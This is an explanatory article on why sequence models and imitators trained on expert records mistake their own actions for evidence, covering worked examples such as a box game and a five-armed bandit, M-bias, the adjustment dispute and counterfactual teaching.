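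### The prize or the frog

In the smallest example, one of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. Each round, the prize goes into one of the boxes at random, and someone tells the expert which one. The expert always opens that box. The records list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but omit the tip.

A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and finds a prize every time. Both predictions are correct for the expert. When the model plays, it gets no tip, so it samples a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

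Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. Then

Seeing: P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

Doing: P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½

As with the barometer, only the weights differ. The choice of box 1 shows that the prize is there if an expert made it, but shows nothing about where the prize is if a model chose at random.

If the records included the tip, and the model received one when it played, it would open the right box and its prediction would be correct. The prediction would also be correct in a rigged game where a stagehand puts the prize in a box after the player chooses it. The rigged game produces the same records as the original, so, as in the two-coin proof, telling which prediction is right requires knowing how the game works.

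*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the same mismatch for imitation in general. The demonstrations come from the observational distribution, but an imitator that acts by its own rule produces an interventional one. Anything the expert could see but the imitator cannot becomes an additional hidden confounder.

### Why forcing the actions in order does not help

In the box game, a forced rollout deletes the factor for the 50–50 choice of box, and deleting it does no harm. The error comes from the remaining factor, the 100% chance of a prize given the box, because the model learned it from rounds in which the choice of box revealed the prize's location.

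For a longer sequence of actions aₖ and observations oₖ, a perfectly trained model's next-step probability equals an average over the hidden variable:

P(next | history) = Σ P(next | θ, history) · P(θ | history)

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(oₖ | θ, earlier steps) · Π P(aₖ | θ, earlier steps)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The network need not calculate any of this explicitly, since training drives its output towards the same number. The last product is the likelihood of the past actions, or how probable it is that an expert who knew θ would have taken them. If the model took the actions without knowing θ, that product should not be there:

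P(θ | do(actions), observations) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(oₖ | θ, earlier steps)

This product weights the possible values of θ, much as conditioning on a car's planned path weighted the other driver's futures. Following time order removed that earlier weighting, but it does not remove this one because the model never samples θ. Every probability the model learned is already averaged over θ, and those probabilities alone are not enough to undo the averaging. Undoing it requires an explicit model of θ or a different kind of training, such as the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues propose.

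### Five arms and one failure

The second example is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. The best of the five arms pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best arm picks it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model learns from the expert's choices and rewards without being told which arm is best.

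Suppose the model tries an arm and gets nothing. Before the try, each arm had a 0.20 chance of being the best. The chance for the arm it tried is now

Conditioning on the action: (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33

Treating it as an intervention: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.08

Each time an arm fails, its odds against any other arm double. The failure correctly divides those odds by three, but conditioning on the model's choice of that arm as if an expert had made it multiplies them by six.

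| What has happened so far | Chance that the arm is best, by conditioning | Chance that the arm is best, by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One try, result unknown | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| One try, with a reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| One try, no reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Five tries, no reward | 0.89 | 0.001 |

After one failure, a model that conditions on its action has a 27% chance of picking the same arm again, up from 20% at the start. If the model treats its action as an intervention instead, the chance falls to 14%.

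The effect is easiest to see if we remove the rewards. The model then samples each action from its prediction of an expert's next action, so its sequences have the same distribution as those of experts with randomly assigned best arms. After a few dozen actions, it will usually assign nearly all its probability to one arm being best, as it would after seeing a real expert's actions, but it will be right only one time in five.

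Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. With interventions, it tried more arms early and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs. Six runs can only illustrate the difference, and they don't fit the stated settings well. Under those settings, no arm should have more than a 60% chance of being picked, yet in one conditioning run the model picked the same arm 18 times in a row, which should happen in fewer than one run in a thousand.

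The intervention method is one statisticians already knew as Thompson sampling. At each step, the computer samples a value of θ from the current probabilities and does what the expert would do if that value were right. Ortega and colleagues cite proofs that this converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

### When the observations give the answer away

Self-delusion does not occur without a hidden confounder. When there is one, Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible if the observations reveal enough about it, and they think the observations do so in many practical domains.

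We can check this by adding a note to the box game. Suppose the note names the right box 99% of the time and appears in both the records and the model's input. The model opens the named box in 99% of rounds. It still predicts a prize with certainty, and now finds one in 98% of rounds. The average error shrinks from 50 percentage points to 2.

In the remaining 1% of rounds, the model opens the other box. It again predicts a prize with certainty, but the true chance is 1%. The average error is small only because the model rarely goes against the note. A user who forces unusual actions to explore them will see this large error more often.

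### Delusion and confusion

Ortega and colleagues call θ a confounder, yet they say in a footnote that self-delusion is "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding". The works cited there concern models that rely on incidental features of their observations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the classic case, usually called causal confusion. A model learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard. The brake light on the dashboard is on whenever the driver has been braking, so the model learns to brake when the light is on instead of when there is something to brake for.

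In that case the model misuses an observation, and covering the light can fix the problem. Self-delusion instead comes from the model's own actions, and the fix is to show the model what the expert knew.

The two problems still seem somewhat related. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats both as cases of a hidden cause. A hazard on the road makes the expert brake, and braking switches on the light. The problems also overlap once the model is driving. If it brakes for no reason, its braking switches on the light, which it then treats as a signal to keep braking.

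### Writers who knew more than their text

For a language model, actions and observations are both tokens. Text a user types is an observation, and text the model generates is an action. The hidden variable is whatever the writers of the training text knew, felt or intended but did not write down.

Ortega and colleagues work through a four-word example in which the user supplies the first word, the model generates the second, and the user supplies the third. To predict the fourth, the model should infer the hidden variable from the first and third words. It may use the second as context for the third, but not as evidence about the hidden variable. An ordinary language model treats all three as evidence, because a person chose every word in its training text for a reason.

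Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe how this could make a model keep building on something it made up. Suppose someone asks about a research paper whose author the model can't identify, and it guesses "Maxwell". That guess becomes part of its input, and the model writes the rest of the answer as if Maxwell were the author.

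Suppose that writers who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time, while the model's own guess has a 30% chance of being right. A perfect predictor of human text would put the chance that the name is correct at 30% before writing it and 95% afterwards, even though the model has only sampled a word in between.

Chat systems mark which turns belong to the user and which to the model, so they often provide the information needed to separate actions from observations. But the markers only help if training attaches the right meaning to them. Fine-tuning a model on example answers by people who knew the facts again labels informed writers' work as the model's. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) addresses this problem, arguing that fine-tuning on answers with facts the base model lacks creates pressure to make unsupported claims. It proposes replacing those answers with ones closer to what the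 base model already knows.

### What tests of language models have found

If a model did not treat its own guesses as evidence, seeing an earlier guess should not affect its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) comes close to testing this. Models answered a question, received advice and then answered again. They changed their answers in 17.2% of cases when their first answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden. This looks like self-delusion, but if a model did some work to reach its first answer, sticking to it can be sensible because the answer is a record of that work.

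In a bandit, the experimenter can rule out the possibility that an action is frequent because it is good. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of choices among ten buttons. A random rule had made the choices, so how often a button appeared was unrelated to how good it was. They then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to continue other people's behaviour.

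The larger model instead settled too early on the best button it had tried, leaving about a third of the buttons untested. This is greedy exploitation rather than self-delusion, because the model relied on rewards, which are real evidence. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports similar behavior in bandits with two equally good arms. The models almost always chose the same arm first, and early wins kept them on it.

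In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by putting wrong answers into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier turns or as the user's suggestions.

| Effect of the inserted text | As the model's own turns | As the user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in coding accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Drop in accuracy on geometry problems | 37% | 39% |
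| Responses that switch sides on a controversial claim | 28% | 18% |

Under Ortega and colleagues' argument, a user's suggestion is evidence, though often weak, but the model's own earlier guess is not. The models gave the two roughly similar weight. Self-delusion would produce this result, but the large effect of user suggestions also points to a broader tendency to go along with whatever is in the conversation. The researchers also inserted the supposed earlier turns, so the test does not measure how models treat their own real mistakes.

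Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller models difficult science questions with four options and repeatedly showed each model the same wrong answer, presented as its own earlier choice. After two showings, between 45% and 87% of the models' errors repeated that answer, and after ten, the range rose to between 75% and 99%. A model that chose at random among the wrong options would repeat it in a third of its errors. The increase resembles the bandit, where every repeated action multiplies the odds again, but simple copying would also produce it.

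In some cases the hidden variable may be the writer's competence. Text with many mistakes usually comes from someone who will make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long tasks, models whose history contained errors made more new errors than the history's length alone would explain. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models when they used "thinking" mode to reason before answering. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

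Other results are hard to explain as mistaken inference. If a wrong draft misled a model only because the model treated it as evidence, the draft should stop affecting the model once the model judges it wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested this on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. After correctly rejecting the draft, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without one, while Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) also found that models often repeated a mistake they had just caught.

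None of these tests controls what the writers of the training text knew, so they can't separate self-delusion from copying. Douglas and colleagues controlled this using a much smaller model. Their game is a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code and open the lock at the first attempt. A transformer trained on the experts' games can learn the ten fixed digits but can only guess the other five, yet it predicts that the lock will open.

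The researchers scored the gap between the model's predictions and the true chance that the lock was open, with 0 meaning no gap. The score fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on the model's own games, with its failures marked as failures. This training taught the model that its guesses could fail but not what the code was, and the share of correct solutions barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

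This worked because the new games recorded what really happened to the lock. But Ortega and colleagues warn that when a model's text goes back into training data and nothing checks it against the world, training on it only confirms the model's delusions.

### Asking for a good result

People usually want a model to choose well, not just imitate the expert. A popular shortcut is to condition the model on a good result. In driving, this made a model too optimistic about other drivers. Ortega and colleagues explain why a hidden variable θ causes a similar problem. The user picked the desired result, so it carries no information about θ, but conditioning on it still changes the model's estimate of θ.

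The damage shows up if the box game also has a machine that gives out a prize 70% of the time. The expert gets a tip in half the rounds and opens the right box, but uses the machine when there is no tip. The records again omit the tip. In 1,000 rounds, the boxes produce 500 prizes and the machine 350, so 59% of the prizes come from boxes.

| How a model without the tip chooses | How often it opens a box | How often it wins |
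|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert's frequencies | 50% | 60% |
| Conditions on winning a prize | 59% | 58% |
| Takes the action with the best record | 100% | 50% |
| Always uses the machine | 0% | 70% |

Conditioning on a prize makes prizes rarer, because it makes the model choose the boxes more often, and they did well in the records only thanks to the tips.

When nothing is hidden, conditioning on success can help a lot. Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on every possible game of noughts and crosses and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. Conditioning on victory raised its average score from 0.57 to 0.71 when it went first, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a draw ½.

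Even then, the result can fall short of the best play. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. If random players generate the records, two thirds of the winning games start with a heart, so a model conditioned on winning starts with a heart two thirds of the time. The same model would be certain to win if it started with a diamond, because it would then continue with diamonds. It starts with a heart more often because the recorded players who started with a diamond usually went on to lose.

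Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own winning games leads to optimal play, as long as it starts with some chance of taking every action. In the card game, the share of hearts on the first move falls from two thirds to a half, then a third, then a fifth.

### Predicting the future first

Some recent robot controllers predict the future before they choose an action. These world-action models generate, for example, a video of the next few seconds and then infer which action would go with it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, asks whether this gives them more control than plain imitation. With history h, action a and future y, a perfectly trained model of this kind picks actions with probability

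Σ P(y | h) · P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

The right-hand side is how often the demonstrator took that action, so predicting the future first does not change how often the model takes it. In the original box game, the model first predicts a prize, then infers that the two boxes are equally likely to have been opened given a prize, and so opens one at random. It opens each box as often as the expert does, but its choice doesn't depend on the prize's location as the expert's does, so it wins half the time.

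Yu's result is purely theoretical and assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it doesn't rule out practical benefits, such as learning from large collections of video. It also holds only if the model samples futures in proportion to their probability. If one future has a 60% chance and another 40%, a controller that always acts on the more likely one no longer matches the demonstrator. A controller that picks the most desirable future is conditioning on a good result and has the problems that come with doing so.

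The same trained model can also compare actions directly. Bayes' rule turns its two parts into P(y | h, a), the probability of each future given each action, so a planner can look for the action with the best prospects. Yu shows that these probabilities are the true effects of the actions if the data have action support and no confounder is hidden. In the game with the machine, the tip is a hidden confounder because the history lacks it. The calculation gives a 100% chance of a prize for either box and 70% for the machine, so the planner opens a box.

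## Which spurious correlations does time order leave in or add?

Self-delusion arises when a model chooses its own actions. Even if a person forces the actions and the model predicts everything else in time order, the answer can be wrong because the time steps are too long, the model receives too little of the past, or the records list events out of order. Adding a true piece of history can also create a spurious correlation between two unrelated variables.

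### Effects faster than a time step

Building a time-ordered model requires choosing a step length. MotionLM uses half-second steps, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster than that. If someone reacts in 0.3 seconds, the response to any action in the first 0.2 seconds of a step falls within the same step. If actions are spread evenly over time, this happens for 40% of them.

Suppose a car brakes in 10% of steps, and an automated car close behind it can react within the same step. The follower brakes in 60% of the steps in which the front car brakes and in 2% of the others, or 7.8% of steps overall. If a planner makes the front car brake, the true chance that the follower brakes in the same step is 60%. The forced rollout gives 7.8%, because the model's prediction for the follower cannot use the front car's braking until the next step.

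Followers in the rollouts do not fully make up for the delay at the next step. In the logs, only the slower 40% of followers had not yet braked after the front car did. The model learned what happens next from those cases, but it uses them to predict the next step in the 92% of rollouts in which the follower did not brake at once. A planner would therefore overestimate the risk of being hit from behind.

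The same assumption is harmless if the planner is in the rear car, because forcing that car's action should not change what the front car does in the same step, and in the model it doesn't. An engineer could let the model represent the rear car's fast reaction by sampling the front car's token first within each step, but this requires knowing which car reacts to which. If the rear car's token were sampled first, forcing its action would change the prediction for the front car, which is acausal conditioning within a single step.

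Seff and colleagues varied how often the road users in the model could observe each other, from once at the start of the eight-second forecast to twice a second. Forecasts generally improved as the frequency increased. Twice a second was the highest frequency they tried, so the experiment doesn't show how much a shorter interval between observations would help.

### When a recorded cause drops out

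A recorded cause can still act as a hidden confounder if the model's input omits it. In the early-braking example, this happens if the model receives only the last two entries of each journey, the braking and the skid.

In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in agents that plan using a model of their own past experience. Predicting every camera image on the way to a future reward takes a lot of computation, so many planners use a partial model, which leaves out some observations. Some partial models predict the reward from only the starting point and the list of actions.

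In the paper's example, an agent can visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability and then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives -0.5, and running away gives 0. An agent that hugs either bear averages 0.25, and one that hugs only teddies averages 0.5. Staying at home gives 0.6, which is more than both, so the agent should stay at home.

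Suppose the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but a random slip makes it do the opposite in 5% of encounters. In its records, 95% of hugs are with teddies, and the average reward for a hug is 0.925. A partial model that receives the actions but not the type of bear predicts a reward of 0.925 for visiting the forest and hugging, so the planner leaves home. The type of bear influenced both the action and the reward, so omitting it from the model made it a hidden confounder. Rezende and colleagues note that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

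A full forced rollout would draw the bear first and then force the hug, which gives the correct 0.25. Rezende and colleagues' cheaper solution is to add the action the agent intended before any random slip. The bear affects the agent's action only through this intention, so averaging over intentions removes the confounding:

Average reward under do(hug) = Σ P(intention) · (average reward given the intention and a hug) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25

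An intention is much easier to predict than an image, since it has only as many possible values as there are actions. The planner can also evaluate the policy of following the intention, which earns 0.5. Action support requires the random slips, because without them no hug in the records would follow an intention to run.

Rezende and colleagues calculated what models would learn from 500 randomly generated ways of behaving in the forest. Models without the intention gave less realistic estimates as the behaviour improved, because a skilled agent's actions reveal more about the bear. When models included the intention, the agent could always achieve the estimated reward. In a small version of Pac-Man, planners earned visibly less reward with the uncorrected model. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model generated food in about half its rollouts, as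 it should, while the uncorrected model generated it too often.

The fix works because engineers can record their own program's intended actions, but a log of human driving doesn't include the driver's intended actions. The fix also covers only changes in how the agent chooses its actions, not other interventions in its environment.

MotionLM's input includes the traffic lights only up to the moment the prediction starts. Suppose a light turns red three seconds later and two cars in parallel lanes brake, one slightly after the other. The model does not receive the change of light, so the first car's braking becomes its best evidence that the second will brake. If a planner forces the first car to brake on a green light, the second car becomes more likely to brake in the rollout, although its driver has no reason to.

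### When the text gives the effect first

An engineer can sort weather readings by date, but text often gives the outcome before its cause, as in "the car skidded because the road was icy". Suppose reports of the 10,000 journeys all mention whether the car skidded before they mention the road surface. Of the 1,016 journeys with a skid, 640 were on ice, so a model correctly gives a 63% chance of ice when a report mentions a skid. But if a test driver deliberately puts a car into a skid on a random journey, the chance of ice is still 20%. A rollout in the order of the text would give 63% for this journey as well, because the model treats the forced skid as evidence about the road.

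Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that next-token training does not distinguish forward from reversed text because, under certain technical assumptions, a text and its reversal give the same loss. The paper reports no experiments. Its conclusion is stronger than the equality supports, because two models can have the same loss and still learn different things. A model trained on ordinary text can also learn the meanings of "because", "after" and the past tense, which convey a lot about the order of events.

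Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested whether language models distinguish the order in which events happen from the order in which a text mentions them. They invented 100 events, with names like "event12", so that a model could not have read about them before, and generated 40,000 short texts describing how the events were related. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 36,000 of these texts. For each test pair, the model then had to choose whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other.

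One version of the training texts always put the earlier event first in the sentence, and another always put the later event first. In every test pair, X caused Y in the graph behind the texts. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model chose the answer that X caused Y.

| Form of the training sentences | Answer worded "X can cause Y" | Answer worded "Y can be caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
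| "X happened before Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "Y happened after X" | 0% | 100% |

The two training sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two answers. The model chose the correct answer only when its wording put the events in the same order as the training sentences. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters had the same fault. Ordinary text gives this shortcut some support. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public text collection, for 40 familiar cause-and-effect pairs, such as smoking and cancer. When the two appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time.

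Rewording even 10% of the training sentences to mention the events in the opposite order greatly weakened the habit. With the order fully mixed, the model correctly ruled out a later event as the cause of an earlier one in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But it also tended to infer that the earlier event caused the later one, a mistake called the post hoc fallacy, and larger models made it more often. In the tested pairs, the earlier event did cause the later one, but time order alone did not justify that conclusion. The tendency weakened after the researchers added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause each other.

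These results come from models that are now three years old, and they cover what the models said about causes, not their rollouts. More recent work has mostly looked at other mistakes. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes models that said a drink's branding affected health when the data suggested otherwise, and models that mistook random variation for a causal pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) adapts a psychology task in which people judge from a set of cases whether one thing affects another. Neither paper tests mention order, so they don't show whether newer models still make mistakes based on it.

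### When more history makes the answer worse

Giving the model everything that happened before the action can add a spurious correlation, even though it would seem to help in the examples of the bear and the missing traffic light. Let U₁ and U₂ be two hidden fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. Each record first contains H, which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ (their exclusive or, or xor). It then contains X, a copy of U₁, and Y, a copy of U₂.

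| Share of records | U₁ (hidden) | U₂ (hidden) | H | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

X and Y are independent coin flips, but Y equals X whenever H is 0. A perfectly trained model given H = 0 and a forced X = 1 therefore predicts Y = 1 with certainty. The true chance is 50%, because setting X does not affect Y.

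In this example, X and Y share no unrecorded cause. They are correlated because H depends on both coins, so once H is known, the value of one coin reveals the other. A forced rollout is therefore right only if the action and the outcome share no unrecorded cause and the recorded history creates no link between the action and a hidden cause of the outcome.

With fair coins, the errors cancel if the user doesn't supply H. The rollout draws H = 0 and H = 1 equally often, so Y = 1 follows a forced X = 1 in half of rollouts, which is correct. If each coin shows 1 only 10% of the time, the errors don't cancel. The coins match in 82% of cases, so Y = 1 follows a forced X = 1 in 82% of rollouts and a forced X = 0 in 18%. Both figures should be 10%, and a model trained without H would give that result.

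Epidemiologists call this M-bias because the four arrows form the letter M when the two hidden causes are drawn above a row containing X, H and Y.

Driving logs could contain the same pattern. Suppose a car makes a hard stop whenever its driver is distracted or the driver ahead is erratic, and each is independently true on 10% of drives. After a hard stop, the chance that the driver ahead is erratic is 53%. If the car's own driver then follows attentively, distraction cannot explain the stop, so the chance rises to 100%. If an automated system instead takes over after the stop and follows attentively, its attention is no evidence about the driver ahead. The correct chance is still 53%, but a forced rollout gives 100%.

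### The dispute over adjusting for everything

Adjusting for a variable means comparing cases that have the same value of it, then averaging the comparisons over its values. Many statisticians recommend adjusting for everything measured before the treatment, because this makes it more plausible that the treated and untreated cases are otherwise alike. A sequence model does this by default, since it predicts each item from all the earlier ones.

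The dispute over this advice began with a 2007 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Ian Shrier asked in a letter to the journal whether the methods it recommended could increase bias. Pearl wrote in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score* that Rubin's reply had not answered the question. Pearl's example was a study of smoking and lung cancer that adjusts for seat-belt use. Wearing a seat belt may reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which affects smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which affects the risk of cancer. If these attitudes are independent, adjusting for seat-belt use creates a correlation between smoking and cancer. Rubin considered such cases rare and compared them to balancing a cone on its point.

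Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the size of the error for linear models. Let a and b be the strengths of the first hidden cause's effects on X and H, and let c and d be those of the second hidden cause's effects on H and Y. With every variable scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and no true effect of X on Y, adjusting for H gives an estimated effect of

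−abcd / (1 − a²b²)

The error is a product of four numbers below 1, so it is usually tiny. It is −0.0016 when all four strengths are 0.2 and −0.008 when they are all 0.3. It grows quickly for strong effects, reaching −0.32 when they are all 0.7.

Ding and Miratrix then let H also affect X and Y, which makes it a real confounder. If every strength is 0.2, leaving H out gives an error of 0.056, while adjusting for it gives an error of −0.0017. They also argue that the two attitudes in the seat-belt example are probably not independent, since income and family background would affect both. In that case smoking and cancer are already confounded, and adjusting for seat-belt use removes some of the bias. They advise adjusting for everything that precedes treatment, except in extreme cases.

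Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their formulas but not their advice. He called M-bias comparable in size to the confounding that adjustment is supposed to remove. For strengths of 0.6 to 0.7, he put M-bias at 94% to 137% of the confounding. The formula gives 69% to 92% for the same values, which still supports his point. He added that the two biases can reinforce each other or cancel, depending on which effects are negative, so researchers should decide case by case whether to adjust. In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix agreed that M-bias can be large when a system is close to deterministic or when the signs are unfavourable. They maintained that both conditions are uncommon in the social sciences and that adjustment is more likely to help than hurt.

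In *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, Thoemmes (2015) checked millions of combinations of strengths, including negative ones. In the table, a difference in error counts as meaningful if it exceeds 0.05.

| Situation | Adjusting helps | Little difference | Adjusting hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes may be correlated, H affects neither X nor Y | 6% | 81% | 13% |
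| Hidden causes independent, H may affect X and Y | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Both complications possible | 50% | 41% | 9% |

These are shares of a grid of possible values, not estimates of how often each case occurs in real data. They favour adjusting when H may itself be a confounder, which is the usual worry. But in the bottom row, when adjusting hurt, it increased error by 2.42 on average, about ten times the average reduction when it helped. Thoemmes also points out that a researcher who automatically adjusts for everything cannot tell which kind of case they have.

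Linear formulas are less reassuring for sequence models. In the fair-coin example, H has no correlation with either coin, so a linear regression would ignore it and correctly find no effect. A transformer can learn the xor and would then wrongly predict what happens when the action is forced. Entries like H could appear in machine logs, for example an alarm that two sensors disagree when the log omits both readings. If one sensor drives the action and the other drives the outcome, deleting the alarm from the model's input would improve its answers about interventions but make it less accurate on the log, because the alarm helps predict what happened there.

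## What extra data or assumptions make interventions learnable?

Leaving an alarm out of the model's input helps only if the engineer already knows what sets the alarm off. An engineer who can choose the actions at random needs to know much less, because random actions don't depend on any hidden cause.

### Tossing a coin for the action

Suppose a coin decides whether the car brakes early on each of the 10,000 journeys in the icy-road example. Ice is then equally common with and without early braking, so the two groups skid at the true rates of 7.6% and 14%, even if nobody records the road surface. A sequence model trained only on the braking and the skid learns these rates, and its forced rollout needs no correction.

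Randomising actions also prevents self-delusion, which arises because an expert's past actions reveal what the expert knew. Random actions carry no information about hidden facts, so a model trained on them can learn about those facts only from the observations.

The coin can instead override the driver on only a few journeys. If it overrides 5% of them, it assigns early braking to about 250 journeys, enough to estimate the 7.6% risk after early braking with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. But the overrides have to be marked in the log. If they are mixed in with the other journeys, the estimated risk is 20.1%, only slightly below the 21.4% in purely observational records.

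Randomising works only for actions that are safe enough to try, and only if people do what the coin dictates.

### Logs that contain what the decision-maker saw

The next best thing is a log of everything the decision-maker used to choose each action. Conditioning on this recorded past leaves no hidden confounder. Adding extra history then does no harm either, because the remaining randomness in the action is unrelated to any hidden cause.

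Engineers can save the exact inputs of a program that makes decisions, but not those of a human driver. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* notes that researchers widely doubt that typical datasets record every cause shared by the action and the outcome. The paper makes an exception for cases where the recorded past and the action completely determine each outcome, as they might in some engineered systems. No hidden cause can then affect the outcome.

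Even complete logs can lack action support. If a program brakes early on every icy road and on no other, its logs have no examples of not braking early on ice or of braking early elsewhere. Deliberately adding a little randomness to the program's actions fixes this, as the random slips did for the agent that met bears in the forest.

### Records of other people's experiments

Records of experiments can meet the condition without special logging if the experimenters did not already know how the system worked. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate experts who first intervened in an unfamiliar system and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents could then discover and use causal links that never appeared in the training data. Language models could also learn such strategies from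 a few examples of experiments with explanations.

The agents learned from the records how to discover effects, so the result assumes that the learner can later run its own experiments. A forced rollout is not such an experiment, because it doesn't interact with the world. The records must also contain whatever information guided the experimenters. If someone had secretly told them which lever worked, an imitator would have the same problem as the player in the box game, whose model learned from an expert who had been given a tip.

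### Asking the expert during training

When the expert does know more than the records show, Ortega and colleagues' solution is to involve the expert in training. In their scheme, counterfactual teaching, each training game goes as follows:

1. The computer draws the hidden fact θ, such as which arm of a bandit is best, and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take, samples its own action from those probabilities and carries it out.
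3. The expert names the action it would have taken at that point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that action.
4. The world responds to the model's action. The model has to predict this response too, and receives an ordinary loss for the prediction.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The expert's answer affects only the loss and never enters the model's history. Training also treats the sampled action as fixed, so the model can't lower its loss by adjusting how it sampled.

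The five-armed bandit shows why this works. Suppose there are 1,300 training games in which the model picks its first arm at random and gets no reward. That arm is the best one in 100 of them. The expert names it in 60 of those games and in 120 of the other 1,200, so the model minimises its loss by giving it a probability of 180/1,300, or 14%. That is the correct figure for an intervention, whereas training on recordings would give 27%.

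Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions and the world's responses as evidence. It would need separate training to treat an expert's actions as evidence. This matters for language models because either the user or the model could have written any given word. When the model has to account for who wrote each word, three words with two possible values each give 64 histories to learn instead of 8.

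The scheme resembles DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. It was meant to stop small mistakes from leading the learner into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Ortega and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when there is a hidden variable, the learner still needs the expert's answers, however good it is and however much data it has.

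DAgger also works against self-delusion. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, tested it on three simulated control tasks in which only the expert knew a hidden fact, such as which button fired which engine of a spacecraft. DAgger quickly approached the performance of an imitator trained with access to that fact. But it needs an expert to be available throughout training and to judge situations that a competent person would never get into.

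### Why recordings can't replace the expert

Suppose an engineer tries counterfactual teaching with recorded games. The recording shows the expert choosing arm 3, which is enough to compute the first loss. The model then samples arm 1, but the recording doesn't show what reward arm 1 would have given or what the expert would have done next.

Switching to another recording that begins with arm 1 brings the confounding back. Arm 1 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings, compared with 20% of all games, so it pays out 55% of the time instead of 35%. Even a dataset containing every possible game many times over would have this bias.

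In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recorded data alone an open problem. Researchers have since found conditions under which it is possible and shown how abruptly it can fail.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran the five-armed bandit for 2,000 rounds in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varying how often the expert chose a wrong arm and how often the feedback was wrong. A learner that treated its actions as interventions eventually matched the expert at every setting except where the feedback was pure noise. A learner that treated its actions as the expert's either did as well or kept repeating its first arm, and a slight change in the settings could change which of the two happened.

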